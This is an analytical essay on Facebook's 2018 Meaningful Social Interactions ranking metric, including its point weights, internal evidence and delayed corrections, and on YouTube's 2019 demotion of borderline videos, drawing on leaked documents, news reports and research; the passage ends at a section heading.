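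This evidence favours conversation between people who know each other, a much narrower category than interaction in general. Ginsberg and Burke also cited a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health. The study couldn't show causation, but a metric that adds up likes would count the extra likes as a gain.

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and warned that time on Facebook would probably fall. Later that month Facebook (2018) reported that a set of changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) put the fall at about 5%, or about two minutes a day for each of 1.4 billion daily users. The fall happened in the last quarter of 2017, before MSI launched, so it isn't evidence of what MSI did,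 although Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, attributed it to the January announcement.

The company had another reason, which became public in 2021 after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked internal documents. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz, comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the posts that people wrote themselves had been declining for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist admitted in 2020 that they never worked out why the numbers were falling, though they came to think that professionally made content, especially video, was part of the problem. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook's daily users in the United States and Canada also fell for the first time, from 185 million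 to 184 million.

These two reasons are compatible up to a point. If video was crowding out posts from friends, then showing more of those posts could make people feel better and also get them posting again. An employee made roughly this argument in an internal training video, saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the two goals conflict when users quarrel in the comments, which adds comments without making users happier. Facebook built the metric from things it could count, such as the number of comments each day.

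### How Facebook chose the points

The News Feed team adopted the new goal in November 2017 and had a little over a month to decide how many points each action was worth. Metz describes how they did it in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the leaked documents. Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Analysts also used experiments, which had given some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. The points therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback got people to post again, which was the company's internal aim.

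These were the main values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(The two news reports disagree about event invitations. Metz gives 15 points for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 for replying to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP.)

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

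A comment counted as "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. "You are a complete disgrace" has five words and would get as many points as a message of condolence. Messages and reshares could qualify by the same rule or by including a photo or video. All reactions also had equal value. In December 2019, when a "haha" still got as many points as a heart, an employee pointed out that people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

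Some of the survey answers should have made the team cautious. People said that whom they interacted with mattered more to them than the type of interaction. The multipliers for closeness were a weak response to this, since a stranger's significant comment still earned 9 points, nine times the full value of a like. Many users also cared little about having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet the metric gave the maximum score to a reshare with a few words added.

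The survey also seems to have left out what people were saying to each other, which matters because people may value comments in general and still hate a particular one. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that Facebook's account of the work didn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

Facebook says it tested three strengths of the new scale on some of its users before launch. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thought a change like this needed thousands of different tests, because it rewired the whole network.

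### A worked example

In an invented example, a calm post draws 100 likes and 5 comments, while a provocative one draws 40 likes, 20 angry reactions and 25 comments. Every comment is long enough to count as significant, and everyone involved is a friend, so no discount applies.

| | Likes | Angry reactions | Comments | Total, counted equally | MSI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 100 | 0 | 5 | 105 | 100 + 150 = 250 |
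| Provocative post | 40 | 20 | 25 | 85 | 40 + 100 + 750 = 890 |

The calm post scores higher if every action counts the same. Under MSI, the provocative post gets more than three times as many points, and 84% of its total comes from comments.

The discount for strangers isn't enough to reverse this. If strangers had supplied all the activity on the provocative post, it would score 0.3 × 890 = 267, still ahead of the calm post's 250. The provocative post would also lead with a comment weight far below 30. Even if an angry reaction counted no more than a like, any comment weight above 2 points would put it ahead.

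Comments arguably deserve a high weight because they are rarer than likes, and many posts that draw them are what Facebook wanted. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), which announced the change, gives the example of a friend asking for advice. If that friend gets 40 likes and 25 thoughtful replies, the post earns 790 points. The metric works well there, but 25 insults would count as much as the 25 helpful replies.

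Mosseri promised that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. This safeguard helps with crude requests for comments, but not with articles that people sincerely want to argue about. He also announced that the new feed would favour news that prompted lots of discussion.

### The metric and the ranking formula

MSI points measured interactions that had already happened, and Facebook used them to set goals and judge changes to the feed. The ranking formula had to order posts before anyone had reacted to them, so it used predictions. Outsiders know much less about this formula than about the MSI metric, though news reports often treat the published points as the formula's weights.

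Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked note, shows the difference. Staff planned to test ways of slowing inflammatory posts in countries at risk of violence, and they listed MSI as one of the "core growth metrics" they would watch during the test. One of the three planned changes was to remove the value that ranking gave to a model called downstream share MSI. So staff could take an MSI prediction out of the ranking and still use the MSI metric to judge the result.

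Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, reconstructs the formula from the leaked documents and Facebook's public descriptions. In simplified form it is

score = closeness to the poster × sum of [weight of action × p(action)]

Narayanan offers this only as a best understanding, and it is the same kind of value model that other platforms use. The closeness term is unusual because a system that simply predicts engagement should learn without it whether someone prefers friends or brands. Narayanan therefore reads the term as a deliberate attempt to favour friends, even if that somewhat reduced short-term engagement.

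Downstream MSI raised a post in someone's feed if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A post might therefore rank high in a user's feed partly because of how strangers several reshares away were expected to react. This is hard to reconcile with the promise of a feed built around friends and family.

A team whose target is to raise total MSI has a reason to launch any change that raises it, including changes that rank provocative posts above calm ones. This incentive makes uncertainty about the exact ranking weights less important.

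### What happened to usage

The change did much of what the company's internal case required. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, while time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz cites a research note from November 2019 that also records gains in social interactions, daily users and revenue during 2018.

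The two accounts conflict on time spent. According to the 2019 note, people were spending more time looking at their News Feeds. Both accounts could be right if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook, or if the analysts were comparing different groups or periods, but neither report has enough detail to tell. So the public evidence doesn't settle whether MSI led users to spend less time on Facebook.

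In April 2018 Facebook staff noticed that the new goal was reducing daily use among people with Android phones in India. They suggested relying less on MSI and recommending more video, and by the end of September Facebook was using a mixture of the two in 11 countries. This was a quick response to a loss the company could see in its own data, but it also gave people more of the passive viewing that Zuckerberg had called worse for well-being than talking to friends. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer a good way to increase visits, and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

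News publishers lost readers, as Mosseri had warned they might. Traffic in the first half of 2018 was down 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart from the previous six months, according to Comscore figures reported by Hagey and Horwitz. Other factors may have contributed, but the declines are consistent with a feed that showed less public content.

### Whether users were better off

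The results for users were much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 holdout test in which the change increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If 20% of users had chosen the top answer before, 20.1% would choose it afterwards. Facebook also asked people whether they were satisfied with their feed, whether it was relevant and whether it showed them people who were important to them. The last question came close to measuring whether the change had achieved its stated purpose. The differences in people's answers were barely significant or not significant, even with large samples.

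Facebook tested the well-being claim directly by surveying 100,000 people and comparing those with the new ranking to a group kept off it for six months. It found no difference. If the two groups were about equal in size, the rule of thumb n = 16/d² implies that the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of

d = √(16/50,000) ≈ 0.018 standard deviations

The survey would have been less sensitive with a much smaller holdout, but the survey was probably large enough to detect an average improvement that most people would consider worth having. The result counts equally against the ideas that the new feed made the typical user noticeably happier or noticeably more miserable.

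In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their well-being rose and their political views became less polarised. So people were still somewhat better off without Facebook in the year it changed its ranking, which left room for improvement, though leaving Facebook is a much bigger step than getting a different feed.

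In the summer of 2018 Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly and found many who thought their feeds had got worse. This seems to contradict the small rise in top satisfaction, though the two results may measure different things. Users who say the feed has got worse are comparing it with what it used to be, while a holdout test would miss any decline that reached both groups, such as one caused by angrier posts from publishers. Alternatively, most users may have noticed little while a substantial minority disliked the change. The published accounts don't give the share who complained, so it's difficult to choose between these explanations.

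### Friends' posts and reshares

Facebook's researchers found that the part of the change that favored close contacts was working. According to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, posts from close contacts were more reliable and more meaningful to users than posts from people they hardly knew. Before launch, people had likewise told Facebook that the person mattered more than the type of interaction.

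Researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. They said the heavy weight on reshared material was amplifying angry voices, and Hagey and Horwitz report that this effect outweighed the benefits of showing more from close friends.

The concentration of bad content in reshares doesn't by itself show how much worse MSI made the feed, because reshares may have been the worst part of Facebook before 2018 as well. But the metric gave up to 30 points for a reshare, and a ranking term favoured posts likely to spread further, so both probably increased how much of that material people saw. Publishers and political parties told Facebook that they had responded by shifting towards more divisive posts, which would have added to the effect.

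In November 2018 a Facebook researcher looked at whether posts that drew negative comments also got more clicks. They did for posts linking to BuzzFeed, and the same pattern appeared across 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and a shocking story could easily attract both clicks and angry comments without one causing the other. Either way, a publisher looking at its own figures would see that posts with more negative comments tended to get more clicks. The researcher warned that some publishers would take advantage of this to the detriment of their audience.

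### How far the leaked documents can be trusted

Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from Haugen's documents, which include the point values and several experimental results that Facebook had not published. Because employees wrote them at the time for one another, the documents are good evidence of what staff knew and when. A dated warning in a memo, for example, shows that someone inside the company had seen the problem.

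The files are weaker evidence of what the company as a whole believed. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* argues that journalists, its own included, had been naive about the role of posts on Workplace, Facebook's internal social network. Any employee could argue a case there, and colleagues often argued back. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, published 37 of the files and described the collection as "unfiltered, if fragmented". It left out two parts of a series of notes explaining the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information. Readers of the news reports have even less information, since a journalist may quote a result without the size of the test or its margin of error.

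No memo could establish how MSI affected politics, either. Party officials who told Facebook that the algorithm had made them more negative had an obvious interest in blaming it, and BuzzFeed, which also complained, had lost traffic. Their complaints are plausible and consistent with what Facebook's researchers found about reshares, but they don't show how hostile politics would have been under the old ranking.

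### Facebook's defence

Facebook's main public answer to critics came from its spokesman Andy Stone, who told the Wall Street Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why the company has an integrity team to find and reduce the problems.

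Stone's point about history is fair, but it rebuts a stronger claim than Facebook's researchers made. They wrote that the new ranking was having "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, which could be true even if the divisions began long before. Allcott and colleagues' result also suggests that using Facebook added to polarisation in 2018, though it can't separate the effect of ranking from that of the rest of the site.

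A spokeswoman also told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", because ranking had already taken account of likes, comments and shares. Ranking did already use those signals, but changing their weights alone can reverse the order of a feed, as the two invented posts show.

Some months before the leak, Facebook (2021) told the US Senate that its evaluation of employees did "not turn on any single goal or metric", though a company can have many goals and still let one of them decide most launches. Facebook also said it would not consider a team successful if the team's changes increased both engagement and problematic content. Whether it met that standard depends on what it did after its own researchers reported that MSI was increasing both.

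Facebook also defended the change on its original grounds. In a statement carried by Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* (2021), it said research showed that meaningful engagement with friends and family on Facebook was better for people's well-being than the alternative. The studies that Ginsberg and Burke described support this for conversations between close friends, but they don't show that a feed ranked to increase MSI gives people more of those conversations or makes them happier. When Facebook asked 100,000 users, it found no sign that the feed had done so.

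## How long did Facebook take to correct the 2018 change?

Facebook employees warned about two parts of the 2018 ranking long before the company corrected them. One was the extra value of angry reactions, which Facebook removed in autumn 2020 after almost three years. The other was the boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Facebook reduced that boost for political and health posts in spring 2020 but would not go further if engagement suffered. It did not lower the weight of comments and shares on political posts worldwide until July 2022.

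### The angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post article on Haugen's documents, that each reaction was worth five likes from 2017. Facebook's theory was that choosing an emoji took an extra step and showed a stronger response. Facebook told Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted for only "a little more than likes".

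According to Nieman Lab (2021), one employee asked whether the new weight would raise the ratio of controversial to agreeable posts in the feed. Staff also discussed whether it might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and one of them said it was possible.

This warning was a guess, and for a while nobody had much evidence for it. In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction, including anger, to four likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts with misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news, and that political figures were exploiting these reactions. That April Facebook introduced a demotion for posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, though the leaked documents don't show where it applied or what it achieved. An angry reaction could now add to a post's score and also help trigger the demotion.

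In July 2019 staff began to circulate a simpler proposal to cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. "Angry", "wow" and "haha" appeared more often on toxic posts and misinformation. A later version kept "love" and "sad" worth four likes because they seemed safer. An employee described this as an easy fix that raised fewer policy concerns than trying to detect toxic comments. But it required senior managers to accept that different emotions could have different values, and at the last minute Facebook dropped the plan to apply it worldwide. Staff raised the idea again later that year, and one suggested removing the angry button, but the weights did not change.

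Early in 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes, after further research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Metz reports that a proposal dated 31 July set the weight of anger at zero, and that employees learned on 15 September to expect the change around 1 October. The same revision raised "love" to two likes. Facebook also stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments, which people had used to game the ranking when a comment of one full stop counted as 15 likes.

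Facebook was revising both its measure of success and its ranking formula during this period. The internal files that Cameron and colleagues published include notes on changes to the MSI metric in 2020 and a separate note on using p(anger), the predicted chance of an angry reaction, to reduce anger's effect on ranking. The reported weights could belong to either the metric or the ranking formula.

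### How much removing anger achieved

In the invented example, the provocative post had 20 angry reactions and the calm post had none, so each cut lowers only the provocative post's score.

| Period | Points for an angry reaction | Calm post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 5 | 250 | 890 |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | 250 | 870 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 250 | 820 |
| Autumn 2020 | 0 | 250 | 790 |

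After three years of argument about the anger reaction, the provocative post still scores more than three times as many points as the calm one, and 750 of its 790 points come from comments. With anger reactions worth zero, the calm post would score higher only if a comment were worth less than 3 points, a tenth of its value at launch.

The change matters more for posts that make people angry without starting a discussion. A post with 40 likes, 60 angry reactions and 2 comments would score 400 at the launch weights, well ahead of the calm post. With the weight for angry reactions set to zero, it would score 100 and fall behind.

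Facebook's data scientists found that after the company cut the weight of the anger reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and activity on the site did not change. The published accounts don't give the size of these improvements, and the higher weight for the "love" reaction may have contributed to them. Facebook could probably have improved its feed in this way when staff first proposed the cut, about fourteen months earlier.

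One reason activity held steady is that angry reactions were rare. According to a 2020 document, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have made up less than 2% of the points from the three reactions.

The Cato Institute similarly criticized the Post's story, pointing out that "love" had a far greater influence on which posts Facebook promoted because people used it much more often. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post had focused on anger when the extra weight applied to all five new reactions. Both criticisms are fair for the average post. But the data scientists had found that angry reactions were concentrated on some of the worst posts, so the weight could still make a large difference to those posts while hardly affecting the site's totals.

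### Why demotions failed on some posts

Facebook could also demote posts that its systems judged harmful, without changing any weights, by cutting their final scores, for instance by half. This worked for most posts. The average score was a few hundred points, so a post with 400 would drop to 200 and fall below many of its rivals.

In 2019, a Facebook data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts had scores as high as a billion. A demotion that halved such a score would leave 500 million, which would still put the post at the top of the feed. If the competing posts scored 300, Facebook would have to halve the score 22 times to bring it below them. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote, referring to demotions of political content.

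Suppose that a post has score S and that Facebook multiplies it by a fraction k. The post stays above a rival with score T whenever

k · S > T

A demotion that halves a post's score (k = 1/2) changes the order only if the rival has at least half the post's original score. Capping the score S before the demotion would solve this problem, because a suitable k could then bring any post down to the level of its rivals.

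In a simple value model, a score can't exceed the sum of the positive weights, because no probability is greater than 1. For a score to reach a billion, Facebook's formula must have included something else, perhaps predictions of the total number of interactions or several boosts multiplied together.

To encourage live video, Facebook gave it a weight of up to 600. Staff concluded that this helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook capped the weight at 60 only as an emergency measure in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. It did not respond to the Post's questions about the weight.

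An integrity team looking at averages could easily have missed the problem with demotions, because most demoted posts would have moved down as intended. The exceptions were posts with enormous scores, which would have ranked highest without the demotion.

### Reshares and the April 2020 decision

Warnings about the rest of the 2018 formula also came early. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a Facebook official to complain that the new ranking was not rewarding meaningful interactions and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Hagey and Horwitz report that in April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The data scientist argued that harmful posts could go viral before Facebook could catch them.

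Later research supports the focus on depth. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al.) found that misinformation during the 2020 US election relied far more than other content on long, narrow chains of reshares. It also spread more slowly, so limiting the depth of reshares may target misinformation better than limiting their speed.

Facebook's data scientists then examined downstream MSI, the ranking term that rewarded expected activity further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this term for health and civic posts (civic posts are those about politics and public affairs) also reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020, about a year after the proposal on deep reshares.

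Limiting the correction to these categories weakened it in some of the countries where Facebook most feared violence. The change applied only to posts that a classifier recognised as civic, and staff knew that the classifier missed many civic posts in those countries. For the "big levers" experiment, Facebook therefore proposed removing the term for every kind of post. The test was to last a month and cover 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. Staff favoured such measures partly because they didn't require anyone to judge individual posts. One employee asked whether the evidence linking reshare depth to harmful content came only from the United States. A colleague replied that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found that this reduced inflammatory content.

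In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with a plan to extend the downstream MSI change beyond civic and health posts and the few countries already covered. According to her memo about the meeting, he was open to testing it but did not think Facebook could "go broad". She wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

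That condition was hard to meet because MSI counted comments and reshares, and the proposal was to stop promoting posts for being likely to attract them. If the change worked, it would probably lower MSI unless people interacted just as much with the posts they saw instead. Facebook was using MSI to decide whether to correct a fault caused by pursuing it, a year after its own ranking team had given up on MSI as a way to increase visits.

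The Atlantic's *History Will Not Judge Us Kindly* (2021) gives a harsher account. It cites Haugen's filing to the US securities regulator, which alleges that Zuckerberg rejected a change that could have reduced the risk of violence in the 2020 election. Experiments had shown that the change would slow the spread of hateful and violence-inciting posts, but a ranking test can't establish whether it would have reduced election violence. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg allowed further tests, so his refusal was conditional. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokeswoman, denied that Zuckerberg's decisions "cause harm", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

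### Less weight on comments for political posts

On 31 August 2021, sixteen months after that meeting, Facebook announced that it was changing the weights on comments and shares themselves. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) wrote in *Political Content in Feeds*, a public log of the company's policy, that some tests would put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely people were to give negative feedback about it. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

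This correction changed the part of the formula that decides the order of the two invented posts. Facebook did not disclose how far it lowered the weight on comments, so it is unclear whether the correction would reverse that order.

In August 2021 Facebook made the change only for users in its tests on political content. The tests had begun that February with small groups in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States, and Facebook was now adding Costa Rica, Sweden, Spain and Ireland. In May 2022 it reported that people in the tests said they saw less of the content they did not find valuable, but it gave no figures. It applied the new weights worldwide on 19 July 2022, more than three years after the proposal on deep reshares and four and a half years after MSI launched. Political posts made up only about 3% of what people saw, so even then the correction did not affect most of the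 feed.

Data from outside the company also point to 2022 as the more important date. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations, using reactions per post to estimate the posts' visibility. It found no statistically significant drop from one period to the next around the 2021 tests. Around the wider rollout in 2022, average reactions per post fell 34%, from 1,793 to 1,185.

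Reactions to news posts kept falling, to about 78% below their 2021 level, and began a marked recovery only when Meta was ending the policy around the start of 2025. During the decline, reactions to posts from 21 non-news pages, such as shops and sports leagues, rose, and news organisations kept posting at a fairly steady rate. The decline is therefore unlikely to have come from people using Facebook less or publishers no longer supplying news.

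The new weights on comments and shares can't explain the whole fall, because Facebook was also reducing political content in other ways. The Wall Street Journal later reported that in late 2021 Zuckerberg and Meta's board chose the most drastic of several options and told staff to demote posts on sensitive topics as much as possible. Views of posts from publishers that Facebook considered high quality then fell more than views of posts from less trusted ones. Complaints about misinformation rose, and users disliked the result. Meta eventually dropped the most aggressive version, which would have ended all recommendations of political content.

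Talaga and colleagues instead found that low-quality outlets lost the most reactions. They measured reactions over several years and relied on outside ratings of quality, while the Journal's account concerns views and judgements of trust inside Facebook, so both findings could be accurate. The Journal's report does suggest a risk in correcting a ranking by subject, because hiding political subjects altogether also hides good reporting, which a feed can still show if it only stops rewarding quarrels about politics.

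### Why the corrections took so long

The delay over anger was partly due to staff having little evidence for a plausible worry between the 2017 warning and the 2019 findings. Facebook might have learned sooner, since it recorded every reaction and could have compared the amount of misinformation and abuse in feeds with and without the extra weight. Even so, a company can't reasonably act on every objection employees raise before a launch.

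From July 2019 the main obstacle was a disagreement about values. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that provoke it might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. A platform that gives anger no weight may make it harder for people with a real grievance to be heard. A staff member later said that "the voice of caution won out" when Facebook decided not to distinguish between reactions, and so between emotions.

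Equal weights were still not neutral, because Facebook had already decided that an angry reaction was worth four or five likes. Zuckerberg had once told a user that the angry face could express dislike, but anyone who used it that way made Facebook more likely to show posts of the same kind. Whatever one thinks of anger in politics, the weight relied on a doubtful assumption about what people meant by the emoji.

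The research that helped end the argument examined the narrower question of how people felt when others reacted angrily to their posts. It gave Facebook a reason to act that didn't depend on whether anger was good for public life. But it didn't really answer the point about protest, since corrupt officials presumably dislike angry reactions too.

Staff outside the ranking team also had a say. Metz reports that before settling on zero, employees asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". According to an internal Facebook document, public policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to its algorithms. Such reviews can catch problems that engineers overlook, but they also let more people delay or oppose a change.

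The possible loss of engagement was the main obstacle to a broader correction for reshares after April 2020. Facebook had test results by then, and it had accepted the case for change on civic and health posts. It also didn't need to decide how to value an emotion, because a limit on reshare depth applies whatever a post is about. Better experiments could have produced evidence about anger sooner, but for reshares they would have helped only by showing that the loss was small enough for Zuckerberg to accept.

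Facebook's public replies dealt mostly with whether its ranking had caused political polarisation. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to employees shortly before Haugen appeared on television in 2021, the company argued that polarisation had fallen in several countries with high social media use, and that polarising posts also circulate on messaging apps that have no ranking. On the corrections, it wrote that it had "further refined and improved" MSI over time, as it does with all ranking metrics. Lever told the Post that Facebook was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, so that it could show less of it.

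Facebook kept refining the metric, but these replies don't explain why it rejected some refinements when staff first proposed them. One was a cut to the weight given to angry reactions, which Facebook later made without any measured loss of activity.

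## Did YouTube's 2019 demotion of borderline content work?

After the demotion, YouTube recommended the targeted videos less often, at least for a while. It is harder to say how much less people watched them. YouTube announced the change on 25 January 2019, under pressure from legislators and the press, and by December it reported that one kind of viewing had fallen by 70%. Outside researchers also found a large fall in recommendations of conspiracy videos, followed by a partial rebound.

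Facebook's corrections changed how many points a comment or an angry reaction earned. YouTube instead asked people to judge the content of videos, so a video could lose recommendations no matter how long people watched it.

### How YouTube finds and demotes a video

Borderline content is YouTube's name for videos that come close to breaking its rules without breaking them. YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer of these videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were videos promoting a fake cure for a serious illness, claiming that the earth is flat or making blatantly false claims about 9/11. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of the videos on the site, and it started with a very small set in the United States.

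YouTube first asks raters from outside the company to assess, among other things, whether a video promotes unsubstantiated conspiracy theories or inaccurate information. YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations* explains that the raters follow the same public guidelines that Google uses for search results, and that they are separate from the reviewers who enforce the site's rules. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors assess videos about specific medical treatments. YouTube then trains machine-learning models on the raters' consensus. The models review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, most of which no rater sees, and YouTube recommends flagged videos less often.

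Combining several opinions makes the training labels more reliable. If each of nine raters is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Taking a majority doesn't help when all the raters make the same mistake, for example because the guidelines are unclear about a topic.

Borderline videos are also rare, which makes them hard to pick out. Suppose that 500 of every 100,000 videos are borderline, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 450 borderline videos and 995 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of the demoted videos would be harmless. Flagging only the videos with the highest scores would reduce these errors, but more borderline videos would then escape. (The rates are invented for illustration.)

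A flagged video stays on the site. People can still find it through search, and YouTube may still recommend it to the channel's subscribers. According to Tubefilter (2022), the policy would ideally limit the video's audience to people who already follow the creator.

Deleting such videos would be simpler, but it can backfire. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of *Plandemic*, an anti-vaccine film that spread in May 2020. After YouTube removed it, people kept uploading copies for the rest of the month and began sharing it from BitChute, a video site with little moderation. Buntain and colleagues suggest that demoting the film might have avoided this, though nobody can test that now.

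Demotion is also much less visible than deletion. Buntain and colleagues point out that creators can't tell when YouTube has flagged their videos, so they can't challenge the decision. Outsiders can't look up the flagged videos, so every independent test of the policy depends on the researchers' own list of videos or channels that YouTube probably demoted.

### Why act on videos that break no rules?

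The best-known argument for demoting borderline content is based on a pattern that Mark Zuckerberg described in a long note in November 2018. He wrote that engagement rises as content gets closer to the limit of the rules, even when people dislike it. The Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) later released the note as part of an email from a Facebook employee. According to Zuckerberg, the pattern held for almost every category of content, including revealing photos and offensive posts that fell just short of Facebook's definition of hate speech.

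Stricter rules wouldn't solve this, because they would remove some posts and leave the next most provocative ones with the advantage. Zuckerberg told reporters on a call the same day that the pattern seemed to hold wherever the company set its limits (Facebook, 2018). He proposed reducing a post's distribution more the closer it came to the limit, so that creators would gain nothing by approaching it. Meta still had a version of this policy in July 2025, covering content such as sexually suggestive poses, profanity and gory images.

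The shape of the penalty matters. Let x be how close a post comes to the limit, from 0 for a harmless post to 1 for one at the limit, and suppose that engagement is proportional to 1 + x. Without a demotion, a creator who wants attention will choose x = 1. If the platform multiplies each post's distribution by 1 − x, total engagement becomes

(1 + x)(1 − x) = 1 − x²

which is highest at x = 0. But if the platform demotes only posts above x = 0.9, the creator's best choice is to stop just short of 0.9. The demotion then works like a second rule, with posts crowding up against it just as they crowded up against the first. YouTube's announcement doesn't say which kind of penalty it uses.

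YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, denied that extreme videos had this advantage on YouTube, saying that they did not drive higher engagement. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) were sceptical in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, partly because of what Zuckerberg had said. Neither executive's statement settles the matter, since Zuckerberg gave no figures and was describing Facebook. If Mohan was right, YouTube lost little viewing by demoting these videos. If the Facebook pattern also held on YouTube, the company gave up some viewing for the sake of quality, which would be stronger evidence that platforms will correct profitable failures.

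Macdonald and Vaughan object in principle to penalising content for being close to a platform's limit. They argue that such content is permitted, just as someone driving at 49 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50 has done nothing wrong. This is a good argument against punishing people for borderline posts, but a weaker one against declining to recommend them, because a recommender has to leave out almost everything anyway. The comparison does support criticism of the system's secrecy, since drivers can see the speed limit.

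### What fell by 70%?

YouTube's main evidence is *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published in December 2019. It reported that the company had made more than 30 changes since January, and that US watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation from "non-subscribed recommendations" (presumably recommendations of channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to) had fallen by an average of 70%. According to a footnote, the figure compares the 28-day average from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the level in January, when YouTube first acted. In June the company had reported a fall of more than 50%.

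The 70% figure covers only watch time that came from recommendations. It leaves out people who subscribed to the channel, searched for the video or followed a link from another site. This makes it easy to misread. *YouTube Says Watch-Time On ‘Borderline’ Content By Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%* (Weiss) implies in its headline that the figure covers all viewing by non-subscribers, but it excludes those who arrived through a link on Reddit, for example.

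YouTube also published no absolute numbers. It said only that borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched on the site, and that meditation videos had more daily watch time than borderline content and harmful misinformation combined. Even half of one percent would be five million hours out of every billion watched. Without the starting level, readers can't work out how many hours the demotion removed.

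The comparison between two dates has its own problems. YouTube could have used a holdout, as it did when it demoted tabloid videos in 2015, but the post doesn't report one. January 2019 was also an unusual starting point. Faddoul and colleagues found that recommendations of conspiracy videos had risen sharply at the end of 2018, so some of the later fall might have happened anyway. And if YouTube used its classifier to decide which viewing counted as borderline, any borderline video that the classifier missed would be missing from both the before and after figures.

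In a later fact sheet, YouTube said it aimed to hold views of recommended borderline content from channels people don't subscribe to below 0.5%, and warned that consumption might go "up and down" along the way. YouTube didn't specify there what the 0.5% was a share of. If it meant all views, the target wasn't demanding, because by YouTube's account all borderline content, however viewers found it, was already a fraction of 1% of US watch time in 2019. By March 2021 the company had extended the demotion to every country where it operated.

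### Did YouTube recommend fewer conspiracy videos?

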